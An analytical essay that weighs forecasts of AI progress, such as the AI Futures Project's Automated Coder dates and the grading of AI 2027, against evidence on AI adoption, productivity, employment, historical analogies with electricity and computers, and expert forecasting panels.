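In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part of the speedup that comes from AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive when uplift reached 20x. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028.

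If uplift was only 1.2x in August 2026, as in METR's later trial, the same calculation gives 33 months. But METR collected most of that data in late 2025. At the AI Futures Project's assumed rate of growth, 1.2x in November 2025 would have grown to 1.7x by August 2026, and the Automated Coder would arrive only about three months later than in the original forecast. The trial's low figure is therefore a weak objection to the forecast if uplift grows that quickly.

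The growth rate is much harder to establish. The AI Futures Project relies partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, doubling every two months. However, the first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude's coding tool, while the second is an average from a broader poll. The doubling time also depends heavily on the first figure because it is so close to 1. If it had been 1.5x, the doubling time would be 2.7 months. The AI Futures Project adjusts for Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in capability and for other researchers' opinions, which brings Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time to five months.

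METR's survey points to slower growth. Its respondents put the value of AI at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later, so the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. They expect 2.5x by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Growing from 2x to 20x would take about two and a half years at the first rate and about seven years at the second. These answers concern the value of all kinds of technical work, not coding speed, so they aren't direct estimates of what the AI Futures Project wants to know. But they show that the forecast depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody has measured well.

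The AI Futures Project is somewhat reassured that extrapolations of time horizons and AI company revenue give similar dates. But the same few people chose the assumptions for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Even a correct forecast of the Automated Coder would not account for most of the research process.

Naam looks at the results of AI research instead of the effort saved. In his reading, the rate of gain has not risen, even though AI now writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index support this reading. The best score rose by about 14 points a year between December 2024 and September 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project put the current rate at 15 points a year. Anthropic's models may be an exception.

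AI could be contributing even if the rate of progress is steady, because progress might have slowed without it as ideas became harder to find. A small speedup would also be hard to detect within a few months, since research that was 1.2 times as fast would raise the index score by about 17 points a year instead of 14. A 4x speedup across the industry would be obvious unless something else had sharply slowed progress at the same time.

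## Adoption, output and employment, compared with earlier technologies

Outside the AI companies, many people now use AI, but most use it for a small part of their work. Adoption can therefore look fast or slow, depending on whether a survey measures the number of users or the hours they spend using AI.

### Users and hours of use

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, about one in seven people worldwide, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Over 100 million people paid for it across consumer and business plans. Weekly users rose from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million eight months later, according to announcements listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Growth has since slowed, and the next 400 million took about a year.

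Even so, ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). In their 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say such comparisons mean little, because a social network is of little use until one's friends join, whereas a chatbot is useful on the first day. They also argued that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply after its first two months, once it ran out of curious early users. That claim was out of date when they published it, since ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users. Their more important objection, that access is weak evidence of diffusion, still holds.

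*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports that about 55% of a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from 45% a year earlier. By comparison, only about 20% of Americans used a personal computer three years after IBM's first one went on sale. But people used AI during 5.7% of all working hours, up from 4.1% in November 2024, and by their own estimates it saved them 1.6% of all working hours.

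In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses an older estimate that 0.5–3.5% of working hours were spent using AI, and infers that AI had raised labour productivity by 0.1–0.9%. The later estimates of hours are above that range and rising, but are still only a couple of hours in a 40-hour week. Executives use AI even less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that they averaged 1.5 hours a week, although 69% of the firms used AI.

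Product design can deepen use quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's low figure for daily use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models covers the period before GPT-5, which switches to longer thinking automatically. They say this change dramatically increased the use of such models. Users didn't have to learn a new skill, although using a better model for the same question is a much smaller change than reorganising an office.

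### What firms report

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, but a change to its AI question makes the long-term trend misleading. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function, which also covers a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements. Willison (2026) charts responses to both questions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025. About 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026, and 40.7% by October. Only the increase from 30% to 40.7% measures growth in adoption, because both figures come from the same question.

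In October, AI use was 21–24% among firms with fewer than 50 employees. Most American firms are small, so counting every firm equally gives a low figure. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its workforce. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey questions have used the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The new wording may cause another break in the data series.

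Small firms can adopt AI without changing much about how they operate. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, and 86% said they used AI, up from 56% in 2024. Only 18% of these users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who take a business course are probably keener on new tools, so the 86% is a poor guide to adoption among small firms in general. The low rate of integration is more informative, because even these owners have mostly not reorganised their businesses around AI.

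| Source | Who | Share using AI | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Americans aged 18–64, August 2025 | 55% | 5.7% of working hours |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | 69% | 1.5 hours a week per executive |
| Census Bureau, reported by Willison | American firms with 250 or more employees, October 2026 | 41% | Not measured |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by The Tribune | Graduates of its small-business programme, August 2026 | 86% | 15% of all respondents have fully integrated it |

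### Revenue and what it can forecast

AI companies' revenue suggests more intensive use of AI. Anthropic charges most customers by usage, and its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twelve times as much as a year earlier.

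Much of this growth came from Anthropic's existing customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue grew thirteenfold over twelve months. If the two figures cover the same period, existing customers account for roughly two thirds of the increase. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so use is concentrated.

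OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) warns that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently, so adding their figures gives only a rough total. Together they took in about $27 billion in the quarter, which at an annual rate is around 0.1% of world output. The figures also vary in reliability. American rules require audited annual accounts in a share prospectus like Anthropic's, but quarterly figures are normally unaudited. OpenAI's figures come from its finance chief and an unnamed source.

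Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's rose from 18% to nearly 50%, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Their combined growth therefore slowed from about 75% to a little under 50%. Even growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year.

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of its three methods for forecasting the Automated Coder. It found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It guesses how much revenue a company would have on reaching the Automated Coder, then extends this relationship to estimate the capability level and the date. At 15 index points a year, revenue would grow tenfold annually, but the group expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth. Anthropic's growth in its latest quarter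 was slightly below that range.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If the Automated Coder corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion a year, Anthropic would reach that level in about 14 months with revenue growing tenfold annually, 18 months at sixfold growth and 29 months at threefold growth. The forecast depends little on the growth rate unless growth slows a lot. The $1 trillion figure is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

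Revenue depends on diffusion as well as capability. If insurers spend the next year working out how to use today's models, Anthropic's revenue will rise even if its models don't improve, and the method will wrongly count this as progress towards the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. It gives most weight to its method based on coding uplift, partly because the revenue target is less clear. Still, the figures show that some businesses can increase their use of AI severalfold within a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations always adapt slowly.

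### Effects on output

Firms have benefited less from AI than its suppliers' revenue would suggest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax was flat at 37%. About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percentage point a year.

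Official statistics can't yet confirm or rule out effects this small, because American labour productivity growth varies too much from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, yet it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. If all of the 1.6% of working time that people believe they save had turned into extra output over three years, it would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Some of that time probably goes on longer breaks instead. Economists would need several years of data to separate even half a point from ordinary variation.

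Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If both percentages described the same developers, Amdahl's law would explain the difference if coding had taken up about 36% of the work behind a release. Users' time is a further limit, since it doesn't grow when developers release more apps. But download counts exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may be where much of the benefit goes.

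Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar loss in law and scientific research. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, each lawyer gets more done but the court decides no more cases. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation or other outside constraints hold back the rest.

### Effects on employment

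The best-known evidence that AI reduces employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University examined the monthly payroll records of millions of Americans and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. In the most exposed occupations, including programming and customer service, employment had fallen since late 2022 for workers aged 22 to 25 but had held steady or grown for older workers. The relative decline for young workers was 13% in the first edition. In the August 2026 update, young workers' employment in these jobs was 19% below that of their peers, although the economists found no widespread displacement.

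The gap could have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software developers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that affects the whole firm equally. The gap also remains when they leave out technology companies. But a firm that has to save money may well stop hiring junior programmers and keep hiring warehouse staff, so the within-firm comparison doesn't remove every effect of higher interest rates.

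The timing also weakens the AI explanation. Willison's chart shows that in late 2023, only 3–5% of American firms in each size group told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. AI can hardly have caused much of the decline before then. The later widening is better evidence for it, because firms were using AI far more and the original shocks from interest rates and the pandemic were further in the past.

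In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that adopting chatbots had almost no average effect on workers' pay or hours in Denmark, and they ruled out effects larger than 1%. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for workers who had adopted chatbots and those who had not. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

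A 3% saving gives an employer little reason to cut staff, so the Danish result is unsurprising. It also predates AI agents that can finish several hours of work. And the study follows the pay of people who already work as programmers, so it could find no effect even if young people were struggling to get a first programming job.

Employer surveys support the idea that AI affects hiring before layoffs. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off because of AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. Skipped hires mostly affect young people. If a firm with 100 programmers normally replaces ten a year with graduates and cuts this to five, its workforce shrinks by 5% in the first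 year but its intake of graduates halves. Economy-wide layoffs could therefore stay normal for years while entry-level work became much harder to find.

### Electricity, computers and the delayed gains

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to arrive slowly because the gains from electricity did. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described a delay of about forty years. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose rapidly during the 1920s.

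A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts running through the building. Belts connected each machine to a shaft, so machines had to stand near a shaft. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else. Narayanan said in an interview with O'Reilly that this brought little advantage. Later, factories gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move into light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But old factories still made money, so owners often waited to make this change until they needed a new building.

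David calculated that the spread of these smaller motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. His estimate compares industries, and those already modernising may also have bought more motors. It is therefore weaker evidence than the history of the factories, which shows clearly why motors alone raised productivity so little.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which is now known as the *Solow paradox*. American productivity had grown about 1.5% a year since 1973. Growth rose to nearly 3% a year around 1995, 14 years after IBM introduced its personal computer, and slowed again about a decade later. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found part of the explanation in data on 527 large American firms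 from 1987 to 1994. The productivity gains associated with computers were up to five times as large when measured over five to seven years as when measured over one, which would make sense if firms needed time to change how they worked.

Official statistics can exaggerate the delay, because they mostly ignore the value of reorganisation. Suppose a firm's 100 employees each produce one unit a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its routines around AI. Measured output falls to 90. The next year all 100 work in production and make 1.15 units each, so output rises to 115. The statistics show a 10% fall and then a 28% rise, although the true improvement was 15%. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. In a 2021 paper of that name, they estimated that counting such investment related to computer hardware and software would make American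 productivity in 2017 about 16% higher than official figures showed.

The J-curve might explain AI's small effects so far, but it can be used to excuse almost any disappointing result, because productivity would be weak whether firms were busy reorganising or AI wasn't helping them. A third possibility fits the surveys better, which is that much of the reorganisation seems not to have started. Most firms report no change in productivity, and even among Goldman Sachs's keen small-business owners, few have integrated AI fully. Reorganisation that hasn't started can't yet have produced a large hidden gain.

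### Which delays would AI shorten?

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI could have faster effects than electricity did because it arrives over existing networks, can help with its own installation, and may come to do a person's job instead of giving that person a better tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue like past technologies. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* finds even the Industrial Revolution too weak a comparison, because people could turn to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced mental work too.

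Electrification had several causes of delay, and AI would not affect them all equally:

| Cause of delay | Electric factories | AI | Could an AI worker shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Power stations and lines | Computers and internet access already exist, though chips limit heavy use | Mostly gone already |
| Old equipment | Buildings designed around shafts | Old software and scattered records | Largely, in office work |
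| Know-how | Few engineers had designed an electric factory | Few people know how to redesign work around AI | Partly, since copies can share what they learn |
| Consent | Owners and workers had to accept new routines | Managers, unions, regulators and courts | Little |

AI can use the existing internet, so it avoids much of the delay that electrification faced before 1900, when few factories could buy cheap electric power. The internet doesn't rule out a delay like the two decades that followed. Computers are a fairer comparison because offices already had electricity and telephones, and the gains still took about 14 years from the release of the IBM PC. The same interval from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would end in 2036, and David's forty years would end in 2062. Neither date is a forecast, but 2036 is much closer to Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation than to the slow end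 of "decades".

An AI worker could also make reorganisation less necessary. Replacing a steam engine with a motor saved little because power was a small part of a factory's costs. If power made up 2% of costs and the motor halved that cost, the saving was 1%. Wages are a far larger share. Suppose they make up 60% of a firm's costs, and AI does a third of the work for a tenth of the price. The firm would save 18% of its costs before any reorganisation, and might save more after one.

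This only works if the AI needs no more supervision than the person it replaces, and current products have made some progress toward that. OpenAI's "dots", agents it introduced in September 2026, watch a user's email and calendar and act without waiting for a request. Mediasat reports that each has its own cloud computer for browsing websites and can sign in to accounts with the user's permission. This lets dots use websites built for people, without the site owners having to install anything. But OpenAI still requires the user to confirm every payment.

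Large firms still need people to install AI. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use it. If such projects came to need fewer engineers and finished sooner, that would be a clear sign that AI had begun to do this work itself. Know-how would then stop being scarce, and the delays seen with earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how quickly offices change. Unless that happens, Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to treat AI as a tool that each organisation must learn to use.

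### Medicine and other regulated work

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's World Bank slides instead cite projections that the profession will grow for decades. According to the slides, no known advantage of radiologists over AI seems to explain this expected growth. A radiologist's job may be more than a set of tasks that hospitals can hand over to AI one at a time.

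Billed use of medical AI can grow slowly even after regulators approve the devices. Regulators had approved over 500 when Kevin Wu and colleagues examined American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*. Doctors could bill for only 16 AI procedures. The two most common, for heart disease and diabetic eye disease, had about 67,000 and 15,000 claims. Total use is higher because hospitals also use AI without billing for it separately, but these counts are small for a country of over 300 million people.

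Individual doctors have moved much faster. The American Medical Association found that 66% used AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use includes software that turns dictation into notes, and that doctors remain liable for mistakes and answer to their professional bodies. Hospitals could adopt such tools quickly because notes are easy to check, but the tools can save little time. In a 2025 trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one of two AI note-takers cut the time spent on notes by about 10% and the other had no clear effect.

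A more capable model would immediately make doctors' informal use of AI more valuable. It would do less for a hospital that wanted AI to diagnose patients without a doctor, because the rules on approval, payment and liability would still apply.

Those rules can change sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest, at least for routine decisions. In January 2026, Utah announced a programme that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew certain prescriptions without a doctor. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The state could allow this quickly because a doctor had already chosen the drug and a wrong renewal is fairly easy to catch. A new diagnosis has neither safeguard, so regulators would need much more evidence before they let AI make one alone.

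## Surveys of forecasters and the record of past forecasts

Adoption and productivity data still fit very different futures, so researchers have asked experts for forecasts precise enough to check later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has surveyed a panel of AI experts every month since summer 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members, who come from industry, universities and policy organisations. Narayanan co-wrote the paper. The institute puts the same questions to the public and to *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

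### When the panel expects AGI

In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI, using a demanding definition. The AI must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as a human professional, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that outperformed nearly every programmer and lawyer would not qualify if good psychotherapists still outperformed it.

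According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' figures imply that the chance of AGI is roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by around 2057.

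The panel thinks AI could matter without meeting this definition. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, and another 35% that it would be comparable to that of agriculture or greater.

### Growth in a world of very capable AI

An ordinary growth forecast combines a judgement about AI progress with a judgement about how AI will affect the economy. An economist may forecast 2.5% growth because she thinks AI will stall, or because she thinks even highly capable AI will change output slowly. To separate the two judgements, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked how likely each was and how fast the American economy would grow at each level. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from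 companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; robots wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
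| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents who accepted the scenario therefore couldn't justify a low growth forecast by saying that AI makes too many mistakes.

Weighting the three growth rates by their probabilities gives 2.5%, which is also what the median economist forecast without any scenario:

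0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The 3.3% figure is a poor guide to what very capable AI would do, because most of the years it covers come before AI reaches that level. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more informative. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in that period, the median superforecaster 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. All three are far below the 30% that some economic models produce.

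In the rapid scenario, the economists expected generative AI to assist with 24% of American working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. By then, labour productivity would be growing by 4% a year, compared with 2% in the slow scenario. That difference of two percentage points is only slightly more than the 1.5 points by which productivity growth rose during the computer boom of the 1990s, even though AI in the rapid scenario would outperform people at most tasks. Total output would grow more slowly than productivity, partly because fewer people would work. The economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed roughly half of that fall to AI.

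The reason the economists gave most often was slow and uneven diffusion, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. This is a good reason to expect little growth by 2030, but it is less convincing for the late 2040s, when firms would have had such AI for at least 15 years, about as long as the gains from personal computers took to appear. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh such obstacles, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

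The median forecasts also don't show how uncertain the economists were. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth in 2045–2049 was 1% to 7%.

### Is the dispute about AI or about the economy?

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts of how much AI would add to economic growth. Most economists expected 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year, while most AI insiders expected 3 to 30. He concluded that the two groups disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become rather than what capable AI would do to the economy.

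Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their survey. They broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by source. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

The calculation somewhat understates disagreement about AI because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation attributes any difference in their growth forecasts to disagreement about the economy. But the median growth forecasts for these scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so combining them can't explain much of the 16.1%.

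The 0.3% is also small partly because the economists expect rapid progress to add so little to growth. The middle half of them put the probability of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by about 0.1 points. For someone who thinks it would bring 30% growth, the same move changes expected growth by almost four points. The result therefore describes disagreement among economists and can't be applied directly to the dispute between economists and AI insiders.

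Cunningham and the survey conflict on whether economists forecast modest growth only because they doubt that AI will become very capable. If that were the only reason, telling them to assume very capable AI should have brought their forecasts close to the insiders'. But the assumption added about one percentage point, which left their forecasts within Cunningham's range for economists. GATE, with its default settings, produces explosive growth from AI that can do most tasks, so people can evidently agree about AI's capabilities and still disagree enormously about growth.

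Cunningham may still be partly right about the insiders. Those who forecast 30% growth may be thinking of AI far more capable than the rapid scenario describes, and the survey had no scenario for that. When respondents departed from the scenario, they usually imagined slower progress in robotics, so some of the remaining gap may also reflect different assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues add that they displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept the forecasts close to those rates.

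The survey also missed many of the people whose views are in dispute. Only 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, perhaps because it took eight hours on average. Just two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists. The AI industry respondents were randomly chosen researchers and engineers, whose views may well be less extreme than those of the executives who make public forecasts.

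### Panels have been too slow on benchmarks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of the 172 questions had answers by 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

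The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also remained much more expensive than they had expected. Two climate technologies are weak evidence about AI, but the forecasters underestimated how fast software would advance and overestimated how fast physical equipment would, which fits the slow-diffusion view. Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists also overestimated how soon a technology would replace existing practice.

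More recent panels have made the same mistake about benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 solved only five of the 15 hard problems and, as a reader pointed out, earlier models had already solved three between them.

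The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Naam's figures for autumn 2026 imply that OpenAI's horizon had already reached almost nine hours, although this is an estimate from index scores, not a METR measurement.

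A survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

These errors are a good reason to distrust a panel that expects benchmark progress to slow soon. They are a weaker reason to move its AGI date earlier, because a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that they have little effect on most jobs. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to forecasters' views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A trend line is probably a better guide than a panel to the next year's test scores, but neither has much of a record of predicting adoption over decades.

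A survey is more useful for finding out why people disagree. If economists barely change their forecasts when they assume much better AI, another impressive test score won't persuade them to expect explosive growth. They would need evidence about how AI's capabilities affect economic output.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project publishes new forecasts often enough to show how its members respond to evidence:

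| Date of forecast | Forecast | Reason for the change or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| While writing *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo's median close to the scenario's timeline | Starting point |
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year, but medians later; Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030 | Lifland allowed for unknown errors in the model, which gave December 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI in 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) or 2035 (Lifland) | Not directly comparable, because strong AGI is a harder milestone |
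| December 2025 | Model's date for fully automated coding about a year later | Slower expected growth in chips and staff |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | Not directly comparable, because the Automated Coder is an easier milestone |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Similar dates from three methods, and progress close to *AI 2027*'s pace |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic |

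The changes in these forecasts are hard to follow because the milestones differ. A superhuman coder, for example, is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger. The November 2026 change is larger than it looks because the group now expects AI to surpass human researchers before the date Kokotajlo gave in April for the easier task of automating coding.

Changes this large in both directions mean that the median at any one time deserves little confidence, even though it is sensible to change a forecast in response to new evidence. In August, Brendan Halstead similarly thought the model's 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, so he lowered the figure to 60%.

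The AI Futures Project also made its forecasts harder to grade that month by deciding to assume no deliberate slowdown. It admitted that some members had previously made this assumption and others had not. If a company now pauses training and the Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't arrive in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it described specific developments month by month. The group compares how far each measure has moved since April 2025 with how far it moved in the scenario over the same period. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a milestone set 20 months after the start would take about 27 months to reach.

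In February 2026 the group estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Part of the increase may come from the group's decision to drop older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The group calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace.

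| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | $55 billion a year in 2026 | Ahead; Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year |
| Leading company's value | $1 trillion in April 2026 | 44% of the predicted pace in February's grading, about on trend later that spring |
| AI's effect on the speed of research | Rising uplift | 17% in February's grading |
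| Public attention to AI | Rising | No progress in the chosen survey; the group's largest error |
| China's best models | About six months behind | About seven months behind |
| China's AI policy | Government combines the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | Has apparently not happened |
| Security at the leading company | Protected against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | Not reached, because companies can't yet secure themselves against AI agents |

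Steve Newman objected in Second Thoughts that the 65% average hides the most important failure. The scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, but that measure scored only 17%, while benchmarks and data-centre construction raised the average. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score came mostly from correcting the starting point, because they had come to think that AI was speeding up its development less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo said the speedup had since risen about as steeply as they expected.

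For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the scenario predicted uplift would rise from 1.5x to 2.1x, but the group now thinks it rose from 1.1x to 1.6x. Measured from the original starting point of 1.5x, uplift rose by 0.1 instead of the predicted 0.6, which gives a score of 17%. Measured from the corrected starting point of 1.1x, it rose by 0.5, which gives a score of 83%.

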